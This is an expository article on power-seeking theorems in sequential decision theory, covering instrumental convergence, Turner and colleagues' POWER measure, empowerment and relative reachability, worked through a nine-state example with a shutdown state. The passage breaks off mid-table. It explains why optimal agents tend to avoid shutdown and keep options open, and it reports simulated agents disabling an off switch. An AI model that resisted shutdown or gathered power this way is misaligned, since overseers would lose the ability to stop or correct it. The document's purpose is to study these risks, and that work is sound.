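# Reachable states and power-seeking in sequential decision theory, for free agents and for agents bound by external policies

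## Sequential decisions, policies and reachable states

Sequential decision theory studies agents that make a series of choices, each of which affects both what the agent gets now and what it can do later. Examples include a firm planning its investments over ten years and a program playing chess. The standard model of such problems, the Markov decision process (MDP), came out of operations research in the 1950s. It now underlies most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

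Several theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs) bear on an old suspicion that goal-directed agents will tend to gather power whatever their goals are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The agent in these proofs is free to follow any plan the environment allows. Many agents are less free, such as a clerk who works under a rulebook or an autopilot that a human can override. How the theorems change when someone else restricts the agent's choices is a separate problem that requires some definitions first.

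### The model

An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability for every combination of state, action and next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Some authors use one list of actions for all states. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, instead give each state its own non-empty list, which is more convenient when a rule removes actions.

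One small invented example will serve throughout. It has nine states. From the start state the agent has three actions:

- *off* switches the agent off, and it stays off for good;
- *left* takes it to a left hub, from which it must move on to one of two final states, L1 or L2;
- *right* takes it to a right hub, from which it must move on to one of three final states, R1, R2 or R3.

Every move always succeeds. The agent cannot wait in a hub or go back to the start. Off, L1, L2, R1, R2 and R3 are terminal states, meaning no action leaves them. Modellers usually represent shutdown, here called Off, as a terminal state.

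A reward function gives the agent a goal by assigning a number to every state, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there. This continues in terminal states. An agent that has switched off still occupies a state, so the model keeps adding that state's reward. This is coherent because the reward only measures how well things are going by the standard of some goal, and under some goals the best state is the one in which the machine is off.

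The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as γ². An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step or two, while one with γ near 1 gives rewards in the far future almost full weight. If γ is exactly 1, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so theorists usually model a perfectly patient agent using its average reward per step.

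A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. In the example a policy must settle three things: what to do at the start (three possibilities), at the left hub (two) and at the right hub (three). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 policies, since in a terminal state there is nothing to decide. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts there and follows it. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (2013), in *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, write it as an equation that refers back to itself. In words, the value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the average value of the next state:

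V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(t | s, π(s)) · V(t)

Here R is the reward function, π(s) is the action that the policy π assigns to state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states t. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value from any state. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, notes that a finite MDP with discounting always has at least one policy that is optimal from all states at once and needs no randomness. This depends on the agent being free to combine any choice in one state with any choice in another.

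### Reachable states and visit distributions

The reachable set of a state contains every state that the agent can reach from it with positive probability under some policy. In the example, the reachable set of the start state contains all nine states, including the start itself. Each first action leaves fewer states reachable: four after *right* (the right hub and its three terminal states), three after *left*, and one after *off*.

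Boutilier and his co-authors use reachability to shrink planning problems, a purpose unrelated to power. A planner can ignore states that no sequence of actions can reach from the known starting point. In their factory example, a workshop that lacks the material for either of two parts can never assemble the product that requires both, so the planner can drop that product from the problem before the main computation.

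Reachability is a yes-or-no matter, however. It leaves out how soon the agent arrives and how long it stays, and a goal may care about both. The visit distribution keeps that information. For a given policy and starting state, it lists for every state the discounted expected number of visits:

f(s) = Pr(at s now) + γ · Pr(at s after 1 step) + γ² · Pr(at s after 2 steps) + …

Under the policy that goes right and then to R1, with γ = 0.9, the agent is at the start only at step 0, which contributes 1, and at the right hub only at step 1, which contributes 0.9. It stays in R1 from step 2 onward, which contributes the geometric series 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = γ²/(1 − γ) = 8.1. All other states get 0. Under the policy that switches off immediately, the start gets 1 and the off state gets γ/(1 − γ) = 9.

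Both lists add up to 10. The agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the entries of any visit distribution sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Some papers multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the total is 1 and the list becomes a true probability distribution. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), for instance, does this for visits to state-action pairs. Turner and colleagues leave the total at 1/(1 − γ), and the numbers here use their convention.

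The value of a policy is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its entry in the visit distribution. Suppose that the off state has reward 0.5, R1 has reward 0.6, and every other state has reward 0. At γ = 0.9, switching off is worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and heading for R1 is worth 8.1 × 0.6 = 4.86, so the agent should go right. At γ = 0.5, switching off is worth 0.5 and heading for R1 is worth 0.3, so the agent should switch off. The best choice changes at γ = 5/6, above which the agent is patient enough to accept the detour through the hub for the higher reward at R1.

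Counting visit distributions also measures an agent's options better than counting policies does. Many of the 18 policies differ only in what the agent would do at a hub it never visits. There are six different visit distributions from the start, one for each terminal state. There are three from the right hub, two from the left hub, and one from the off state. Turner and colleagues base their theory, including their measure of how much power an agent has in a state, on these sets of visit distributions.

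### Means that serve many ends

The claim that the theorems make exact predates them, and its first versions used almost no mathematics. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, in the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that wants only to play chess. Even if nobody designed it to value survival or wealth, it has a reason to resist being turned off, because that would stop it from playing chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal, including chess.

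*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is something worth having for what it leads to. The thesis holds that some instrumental values would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, the preservation of one's goals, better reasoning, better technology and resources. He was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental value.

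He also hedged the thesis more than later summaries tend to. An agent that lacks the technology to gather or use resources easily may find them not worth the effort, and an agent that arrives late among equally strong rivals may find no resources left.

In the nine-state example, the thesis is a claim about how many goals favor each first action. Suppose there are six goals, each of which gives reward 1 to one terminal state and 0 to everything else. Three of them require the agent to go right at the start, two require it to go left, and one requires it to switch off. An observer who did not know which of the six goals the agent had would do best to predict that it will go right. But many other collections of goals could count as a "wide range", and it is easy to pick one in which switching off is the most common requirement. The main thing a theorem has to supply is a way of counting goals,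 which Bostrom's wording does not specify.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was an early attempt at a formal version. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one, and the resources determine which actions are available. The agent's utility is a sum of terms, one for the final state of each region. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that region's term never varies, and that it can extract resources there with no lasting loss and use them to carry out a better plan elsewhere than any possible without them. Then every optimal strategy takes at least one resource-producing action in that region, because a strategy that extracts nothing there can do no better elsewhere than the best plan without those resources. The result still holds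 if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain in utility elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's own state could make.

They use the result against an argument they attribute to Tipler, that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. In the model, the agent takes the resources here even when they are abundant elsewhere, unless taking them uses up more resources than it yields.

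The theorem captures Omohundro's reasoning, but much of the conclusion is already in the set-up, because resources enter the model as a separate ingredient whose role is to make more actions available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the independence of the regions is not entirely realistic, and that self-preservation is awkward to express because the agent stands outside its environment. A more important gap for Bostrom's version of the thesis is that their main theorem covers whether extra resources would help an agent with a given utility function, but not how many utility functions this is true for.

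Turner and colleagues cite this work only in passing and do not explain why they started afresh, but a comparison of the two models suggests the reason. An MDP needs no regions, no stock of resources and no utility that splits into a sum. If money or energy is useful, the transitions have to reflect this by letting the agent do more from states where it has them. Shutdown needs no special treatment because it is just another state. Turner and colleagues' theorems also compare whole families of reward functions, which is what a claim about "a wide range of final goals" seemed to require. However, the theorems rely on a different assumption, a symmetry in which the options on one side must contain a copy of the options on the other.

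### External policies

The above applies to an agent that may pick any of its 18 policies. An external policy is a rule or controller, not chosen by the agent, that limits the agent's actions, replaces them, or ties the agent's policy to a given one. These three arrangements work quite differently, and "external policy" is a convenient label for them, not an established term.

The simplest external policy is a fixed list of permitted actions for each state. If the list for the start state leaves out *right*, the agent has 12 permitted policies instead of 18, and its permitted reachable set shrinks from nine states to five: the start, the off state, the left hub, L1 and L2. If the list leaves out *off* instead, the set loses only the off state, which may be the state the designers care about most.

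A controller that can override the agent lets it choose an action but sometimes substitutes a different one. Suppose that when the agent picks *right*, the controller switches it off instead half of the time. The reachable set still contains all nine states, but the visit distribution changes. At γ = 0.9, the policy that heads for R1 puts 8.1 on that state without the controller. With the controller, it puts 4.05 on R1 and 4.5 on the off state.

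The last arrangement requires the agent's policy to stay close to a reference policy. This makes sense only if policies may be random, meaning that the agent chooses each action with some probability. Suppose the reference policy at the start chooses *off* with probability 0.8 and *left* and *right* with probability 0.1 each, and the agent may shift each probability by at most 0.1. The agent can still reach every state, but it can go right with probability at most 0.2. This constraint rules out all 18 policies described earlier, since each of them picks one action at the start with certainty.

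For the six simple goals above, a free agent goes right more often than it takes any other action. Does a similar tendency survive when a rule removes some actions, when a controller can step in, or when the agent must stay close to a policy that mostly switches off? No standard theorem appears to cover all three arrangements, so the answer has to combine published results on related problems with short derivations that connect them.

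## Measuring how much power a state gives an agent

The simplest way to measure the options a state offers is to count its reachable states. In the nine-state example, the right hub ranks first, with four, and the off state last, with one, as most people would expect. But the count leaves out both timing and how reliably the agent can reach each state. If the move from the right hub to R3 worked one time in a thousand and otherwise led to R1, the right hub's count would still be four.

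*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a finer measure. For two states x and y, let N be the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. The discounted reachability of y from x is the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves, where γ^N is 0 if the agent never arrives. With γ = 0.9, R1 has reachability 0.81 from the start, because it is two steps away. From the right hub with the faulty move, R3 has reachability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. If γ is 1, reachability is the largest probability of ever arriving that any policy achieves.

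Even this measure of reachability doesn't capture whether the agent can stay in a state once it arrives. Turner and colleagues give two examples, each with two states, A and B. In the first, the agent can wait in either state or move between them. In the second, it can wait only in A and must return there immediately after each visit to B. B is one step from A in both examples, so its reachability is the same. But an agent that wants to be in B can stay there in the first example, while in the second it can be there only every other step.

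### From average value to POWER

Turner and colleagues solve these problems by starting from goals instead of states. They adopt a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is represented by a reward function, and the optimal value of a state, V*, is the most reward an agent with that goal can expect to collect from there. The state's average optimal value is the mean of V* over a probability distribution of reward functions. Chance, delay and the ability to stay in a state all affect V*, so the average depends on them too.

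For the running example, let every state have an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a hub with k terminal states collects the hub's reward once, moves to the best terminal state and collects that state's reward from then on. The largest of k such random numbers is below x with probability x^k, which makes its average k/(k + 1). The average optimal value of the hub is therefore

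1/2 + γ/(1 − γ) · k/(k + 1)

At γ = 0.9, this is 7.25 for the right hub, 6.5 for the left hub, and 5 for the off state, where the agent collects the same reward forever.

Average optimal value is a flawed measure of power because it includes the reward of the present state, which the agent cannot affect. The uniform example doesn't show this flaw. If the left hub always had reward 10, its average optimal value would be 16, more than twice that of the right hub, although the agent could do no more from there than before. Average optimal value also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 it is 74.75 for the right hub and 50 for the off state, and for a perfectly patient agent there are no finite values to compare.

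Both problems have simple remedies. Subtracting R(s), the present state's reward, deals with the left hub. The entries of a visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the subtraction takes away the one visit at step 0, so the remaining visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) − 1 = γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse of that number makes the weights on future rewards add up to 1. The result is POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

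POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over the distribution of reward functions, and POWER is on the same scale as the rewards. An equivalent definition of POWER is 1 − γ times the average, over reward functions, of the best value the agent can secure for its next state.

In the example, POWER simplifies to k/(k + 1). The right hub has POWER 3/4 and the left hub 2/3, at every discount rate. The off state behaves like a hub with k = 1, so it has POWER 1/2. Its POWER is above 0 because the subtraction removes only the first step's reward, and an agent that is off for good still does well under goals that favor being off.

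The start state's POWER depends on γ. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next step and has three next states to choose from, so POWER is 3/4. At γ = 1, only the final state matters, and there are six to choose from, so POWER is 6/7.

In the definition, the agent learns its goal before it picks the best policy for that goal. If it had to use the same policy for every goal, it would average 1/2 from every state in the example, because all states have the same average reward. The right hub's power is above 1/2 because the agent can choose its policy after learning the goal.

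### Properties

POWER is continuous in the discount rate γ. Turner and colleagues prove the stronger result that a change in γ changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Continuity gives POWER a definite value at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula is undefined. It also means that if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it has strictly more at all discount rates close enough to 1.

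POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment, because no agent can do better than to occupy the best state at every future step. With nine independent uniform rewards, this upper bound is 9/10. A state attains it if the agent can move from there to any state in one deterministic step and then stay. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that for continuous, independent and identically distributed rewards, POWER is at least the expected reward of a single state. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, POWER equals this lower bound only at states where the agent has a single visit distribution left. The off state is one of these, so no state can have less POWER than shutdown on this reward distribution.

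If two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, they have nearly equal POWER. When all rewards lie between b and c, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ), because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one in a single step, which has weight 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The thesis extends this result to environments in which every state can reach every other, perhaps by a long route, where all states have exactly the same POWER at γ = 1. For a very patient agent, large differences in POWER therefore come from moves that it cannot reliably undo. Every move in the running example is of this kind, so the gap between 3/4 and 2/3 does not close as γ approaches 1.

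To compare actions, Turner and colleagues average the POWER of the states each action may lead to. An action seeks more POWER than another if its average is at least as high. *Right* seeks more than *left*, and *left* more than *off*. An action that led to the right hub or the off state with equal probability would average (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 5/8, slightly less than *left*.

A state's POWER does not predict what the agent will do. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet for a patient agent the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability only 1/3. The same numbers arise with three rooms in a row, where the agent can enter at the first room or the second and can wait in any room, but can only move forward. Entering at the first room keeps all three available, but it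 wastes a step unless the first room is the best.

The definition also assumes that the agent can find and follow the best policy the environment allows. Turner and colleagues point out that a policy of picking the winning lottery ticket exists, but that nobody would call the buyer powerful for that reason. In their example, the agent chooses between two sides. One has two final states, each reached by half of the available actions. The other has three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). The side with three final states has more POWER under the definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find two of them. With uniform rewards, its expected reward is then only 1/2 on that side, against 2/3 on the other. They therefore define a variant that replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually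 follow.

### The choice of reward distribution

The values 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 depend on both the transitions and the uniform reward distribution. Suppose each state instead has reward 1 with probability 0.01 and reward 0 otherwise, independently of the others. A hub then has value only if at least one of its terminal states has reward 1. The right hub has POWER 0.0297, the left hub 0.0199 and the off state 0.01, a ratio of almost three to two to one. If the probability is 0.9, the three values are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9, and the hubs are practically equal. The ranking stays the same because the best of three independent draws is on average better than the best of two, but how much the ranking matters depends heavily on how hard goals are to satisfy.

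A distribution that treats states differently can change the ranking. Turner and colleagues take the extreme case of a distribution that always assigns reward 1 to the off state and 0 to every other state. The off state then has POWER 1, the highest possible, and both hubs have 0. A milder distribution can also put the off state first. If the off state's reward is uniform between 0.8 and 1 and all others remain uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has POWER 0.9, compared with 3/4 for the right hub and 2/3 for the left hub, so *off* becomes the action that seeks the most POWER.

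A measure of ability can reasonably depend on the reward distribution, since what someone is able to achieve depends on which achievements count. But this means that whether shutdown gives the agent little power depends on the distribution as well as the environment. To get a claim that holds for more than one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each distribution with every version of it made by permuting which state gets which reward.

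### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, does not depend on goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani illustrate it in *Empowerment* (2013) with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to measure this kind of preparedness in a way that an agent can compute from its immediate surroundings.

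Empowerment treats the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions at one end and its later sensor readings at the other. It is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits one learns about either by knowing the other. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions for A. Actions with random results contribute little, because their outcomes reveal little about what the agent did. When every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

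If the agent can sense which state it is in, the right hub has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the left hub 1 bit and the off state 0. The ranking is the same under POWER. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, whereas shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 under the uniform distribution, because an agent's goal can still be fairly well satisfied when the agent is dead.

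Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on a chosen number of steps n, and that this choice can be arbitrary. They give an example of a state whose empowerment differs between even and odd n and does not converge as n grows. They also describe two environments that have equal empowerment at every n, though only one lets the agent pick the best intermediate state and the best later state independently. POWER is usually higher in that environment.

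They concede that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might handle these cases. Later work has developed this approach. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from a definition by Capdepuy that lets the agent react to what it observes along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) applies the same idea to the full trajectory, so in its deterministic examples empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

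A trajectory version of empowerment still doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Suppose every goal an agent might have concerns only L1 and L2, with the right hub and all three R states always worth 0. The right hub then has POWER 0 but keeps its 1.58 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general form of this for a robot that assists a human. They compare empowerment with a measure built from the probability that the human would attain each of a set of goals if they pursued it. A high score on this measure guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but the reverse doesn't hold, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer an interface with endless controls that do nothing for any of the human's goals. In their simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

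### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues wanted instead to penalize an agent for side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. They compare the agent's current state with a baseline, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability is the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each one is from the current state than from the baseline, with any gain in reachability counted as zero.

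Suppose that in the running example an agent that does nothing drifts into the left hub. If reachability is not discounted, going right makes three of the nine states unreachable (the left hub, L1 and L2), for a penalty of 3/9. Switching off makes the same three unreachable.

| Agent's state | POWER (uniform rewards) | One-step empowerment | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hub | 3/4 | 1.58 bits | 3/9 |
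| Left hub | 2/3 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Off | 1/2 | 0 bits | 3/9 |

The right hub and the off state are at opposite ends of the scale under POWER and empowerment, but they are equally bad under relative reachability. Its penalty depends on which options the agent has lost, and new options do not offset the loss. Krakovna and colleagues regard this as an advantage over empowerment. If an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt, destroys it and leaves something else in its place, the number of reachable states may stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the damage. POWER would miss it for the same reason if each state's reward were drawn independently from the same distribution.

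Krakovna and colleagues also test versions that penalize gains as well as losses. In the running example, this raises the penalty for going right to 7/9, since four states have become newly reachable, and the penalty for switching off to only 4/9. In one of their small simulated worlds, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, agents with a relative reachability penalty on losses alone disabled the switch, while agents with a penalty on both gains and losses left it working. However, they warn that penalizing both can also hold an agent back from changes that people want.

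## Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Some reward distributions give the off state more POWER than any other state, so no theorem can rank shutdown last under every distribution. Nor can a theorem show that agents avoid shutdown under every distribution, because some goals make shutdown the best choice. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an online post that its author has since superseded, describes a skeptic who answers every claim that agents tend to avoid some state with a reward function that sends them there, and who concludes that such claims are subjective. At that time, the existing theorems assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed across states. Turner and colleagues drop this assumption and instead compare each reward function with its permuted versions.

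### How often each action is optimal

The optimality probability of an action is the probability that it is optimal when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. In the easiest case, the rewards of the nine states in the running example are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. A perfectly patient agent maximizes its average reward per step, which depends only on the terminal state it reaches. Each of the six terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so *right* is optimal with probability 3/6, *left* with probability 2/6 and *off* with probability 1/6. For an agent with γ = 0, only the reward of the next state matters. Each of the three possible next states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so each action is optimal with probability 1/3.

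At discount rates in between, the probabilities depend on the distribution. Every policy collects the start state's reward, so it drops out. Multiplying what remains by (1 − γ)/γ puts the best value of each action in a simple form:

- *off*: the reward of the off state
- *left*: (1 − γ) × the reward of the left hub + γ × the higher reward of L1 and L2
- *right*: (1 − γ) × the reward of the right hub + γ × the highest reward of R1, R2 and R3

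For rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Discount rate | *right* | *left* | *off* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The tendency to go right depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no such tendency, however many states lie beyond the hub.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

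A permutation of the states reassigns their rewards so that each state gets exactly one, possibly its own. Nine states have 9! = 362,880 permutations. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that these permutations can turn it into. If all nine rewards differ, the orbit has 362,880 members. If one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, it has nine members, and if all rewards are equal, it has one.

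Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, since a permutation can rearrange the rewards among states in every function the distribution might produce. A distribution that draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution is the only member of its orbit, because relabelling the states doesn't change it. A single reward function can be treated as a distribution that always produces that function, so every result for distributions also applies to individual reward functions.

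Saying that "most" reward functions favor one option over another means that, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favor the first as strictly favor the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the orbit's members, with ties counted as abstentions. The options can be states, compared by POWER, or actions, compared by optimality probability. For a single reward function, an action's optimality probability is 1 if the action is optimal and 0 otherwise.

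Nine reward functions give 1 to one state and 0 to the others. For a perfectly patient agent, *right* is the only optimal action under three of them, *left* under two and *off* under one. The other three reward the start or a hub, where the agent spends at most one step. This has no effect on its long-run average reward, so all three actions tie. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the hubs' rewards also matter, and *right* is the only optimal action under four of the functions, *left* under three and *off* under one, with one tie.

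This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". If the left and right sides were mirror images, most reward functions would favour *right* over *left*, and most would also favour *left* over *right*. Several of the theorems therefore add that the converse fails, meaning that in at least one orbit, strictly more reward functions favour the first option than the second. This cannot be true of every orbit, since a reward function with nine equal rewards always produces a tie.

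The definition also compares only two options at a time. In an orbit with nine different rewards, the right hub has more POWER than the left hub for 3/5 of the members, and the left hub has more than the off state for 2/3. But only 1/3 of the members rank the right hub first, the left hub second and the off state last. Turner and colleagues caution that the majority in each comparison may be made up of different members.

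Finally, every member of an orbit has the same weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how much such theorems bear on the risk from real AI systems.

### Copying one set of options into another

No one could check every orbit separately, because there are infinitely many. The proofs instead use a symmetry of the environment. Consider the swap that exchanges the left hub with the right hub, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2, and leaves the start, the off state and R3 where they are. At γ = 0.9, two visit distributions begin with *left*:

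- 1 on the start, 0.9 on the left hub and 8.1 on L1
- 1 on the start, 0.9 on the left hub and 8.1 on L2

The swap turns them into:

- 1 on the start, 0.9 on the right hub and 8.1 on R1
- 1 on the start, 0.9 on the right hub and 8.1 on R2

The agent can produce both of these by going right, as well as a third, which ends in R3 and has no counterpart on the left.

In general, one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some permutation of the states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The same permutation must work at every discount rate and be its own inverse (an involution), so it can only swap states in pairs or leave them in place.

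Having more reachable states is not enough to satisfy the copy condition. Switching off puts 1 on the start state and 9 on the off state, so its visit distribution has two nonzero entries, while every visit distribution on the right has three. A permutation only reorders entries, so it cannot change how many are nonzero. The options on the right therefore contain no copy of the option to switch off, even though they lead to three terminal states instead of one.

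### Why each reward function has a partner

Suppose L1 has reward 0.9, L2 0.2, R1 0.5, R2 0.1 and R3 0.7, and all other states have reward 0. At γ = 0.9, the best policy on the left is worth 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.29 and the best on the right is worth 8.1 × 0.7 = 5.67, so this reward function favours *left*. After the swap, R1 has reward 0.9, R2 0.2, L1 0.5 and L2 0.1, while R3 still has 0.7. The best policy on the right is now worth 7.29 and the best on the left is worth 8.1 × 0.5 = 4.05, so the new reward function favours *right*.

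The same happens to every reward function that favors *left*, because of a chain of three inequalities:

best right after the swap ≥ best left before > best right before ≥ best left after

The first inequality holds because the right side has a copy of everything the agent could do on the left. The second is the assumption that the original function favors *left*. The third holds because the swap undoes itself, so anything the agent can do on the left after the swap is worth the same as its copy on the right was before the swap. In the example, the chain is 7.29 ≥ 7.29 > 5.67 ≥ 4.05.

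The swap therefore turns each reward function that favors *left* into one in the same orbit that favors *right*. Different functions stay different after the swap, because swapping the rewards back recovers the original function. So at least as many functions in the orbit favor *right* as favor *left*.

The pairing works in only one direction, because some reward functions that favor *right* still favor it after the swap. If R3 has reward 0.95 instead of 0.7, for example, the agent should go right both before and after the swap. Such functions have no counterpart that favors *left*, which is why more functions can favor *right* than *left*.

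An optimal action must also be worth at least as much as any third action, which here is *off*. The swap doesn't change the value of *off*. If *left* was optimal before the swap, it was worth at least as much as *off*, and *right* is worth at least as much after the swap as *left* was before it. This step would fail if *off* led to a state that the swap moves, because *off* could then become the best action. One condition of the theorem on optimal actions rules this out.

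The earlier example of three rooms in a row, which the agent enters at the first room or the second, shows why the permutation has to be its own inverse. With independent uniform rewards, the second entrance is optimal for a patient agent with probability 2/3. A relabeling that is not its own inverse can seem to prove the opposite. Let the second room become the first, the third become the second, and the first become the third. "Enter at the second room and stay" then becomes "enter at the first room and stay", and "enter at the second room and move on to the third" becomes "enter at the first room and move on to the second". Everything the agent can do from the second entrance now has a counterpart from the first. But this relabeling is a cycle of three, so applying it twice does not restore the original labels, and the third inequality in the chain does not follow. No involution gives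 every option from the second entrance a counterpart from the first. Turner and colleagues do not discuss this example in these terms, but the result follows directly from their definitions.

The argument also reaches beyond agents that maximize. Turner and Tadepalli extend it to many other ways of making decisions, which they call retargetable.

### Two results for every discount rate

Both results below use non-dominated visit distributions to represent useful options. A visit distribution is non-dominated if, for at least one reward function and discount rate, it is strictly better than every other visit distribution from the same state. If an agent can wait in either of two neighboring rooms, going back and forth between them forever is dominated, since staying in the better room is always at least as good. All six visit distributions from the start of the running example are non-dominated,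 because each is uniquely optimal when its terminal state has reward 1 and all other states have reward 0.

By Proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions from state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward distributions (those whose rewards stay within fixed limits), at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside that copy, the converse fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The right and left hubs meet all these conditions.

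Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. It requires the visit distributions that begin with a to contain a copy of those that begin with a′. It then has two parts, each with one more condition:

1. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded reward distributions.
2. If the only way to get from s to any state that lies beyond a or a′ is to take one of these two actions in s, or an action with the same transition probabilities, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most reward distributions.

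Both parts hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If action a also leads to a visit distribution that is outside the copy and non-dominated among all those from s, the converses fail at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

With *right* as a and *left* as a′, every condition holds. The agent never returns to the start, it can reach each side only through that side's own action, and the visit distribution that ends in R3 is outside the copy. For most reward functions, *right* is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as *left*, at any discount rate. Turner and colleagues also suggest the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Optimal policies will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would strictly reduce the available options.

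Proposition 6.9 does not cover *right* against *off*, because the copy condition fails. Its conclusion about optimality also fails here, as a short count outside the paper shows. An orbit of 252 reward functions assigns −3 to one state, −1 to two states and 0 to the other six. At every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, *off* is optimal and *right* is not for 66 of these functions, while the reverse is true for 65.

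The count shows how the hub puts the agent at a disadvantage. In 63 members, the right hub has a negative reward and the off state has 0, so *off* is optimal and *right* is not. In another 63, the off state has a negative reward and the right hub has 0, so *right* is optimal. *Off* is also optimal in three more members, where R1, R2 and R3 all have negative rewards, but *right* gains only two more, where the off state and both hubs have negative rewards. *Off* therefore leads by one member out of 252, which is enough to fail the definition of "most" because it has to hold in every orbit.

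The result for POWER is different because POWER excludes the reward of the agent's current state. Proposition 6.6 doesn't directly cover the right hub and the off state, since their visit distributions have different numbers of nonzero entries. But Turner and colleagues derive the proposition from a more general lemma that first removes the visit to the current state. This leaves 1/(1 − γ) on the off state when the agent starts there, and 1/(1 − γ) on R1, R2 or R3 when it starts at the right hub. Swapping the off state with R1 turns the first distribution into one of those available from the right hub. For most reward distributions, *right* therefore seeks at least as much POWER as *off* at every discount rate, even though the corresponding claim about optimal actions is false for discount rates between 0 and 1.

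### Perfect patience and shutdown

To compare *right* with *off* by optimality, Turner and colleagues turn to agents that maximize average reward. Multiply a visit distribution by 1 − γ, so that its entries add up to 1, and let γ approach 1. The limit is a recurrent state distribution, which lists the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. For the policy that goes right and then to R1, the entries are:

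| Discount rate | Start | Right hub | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
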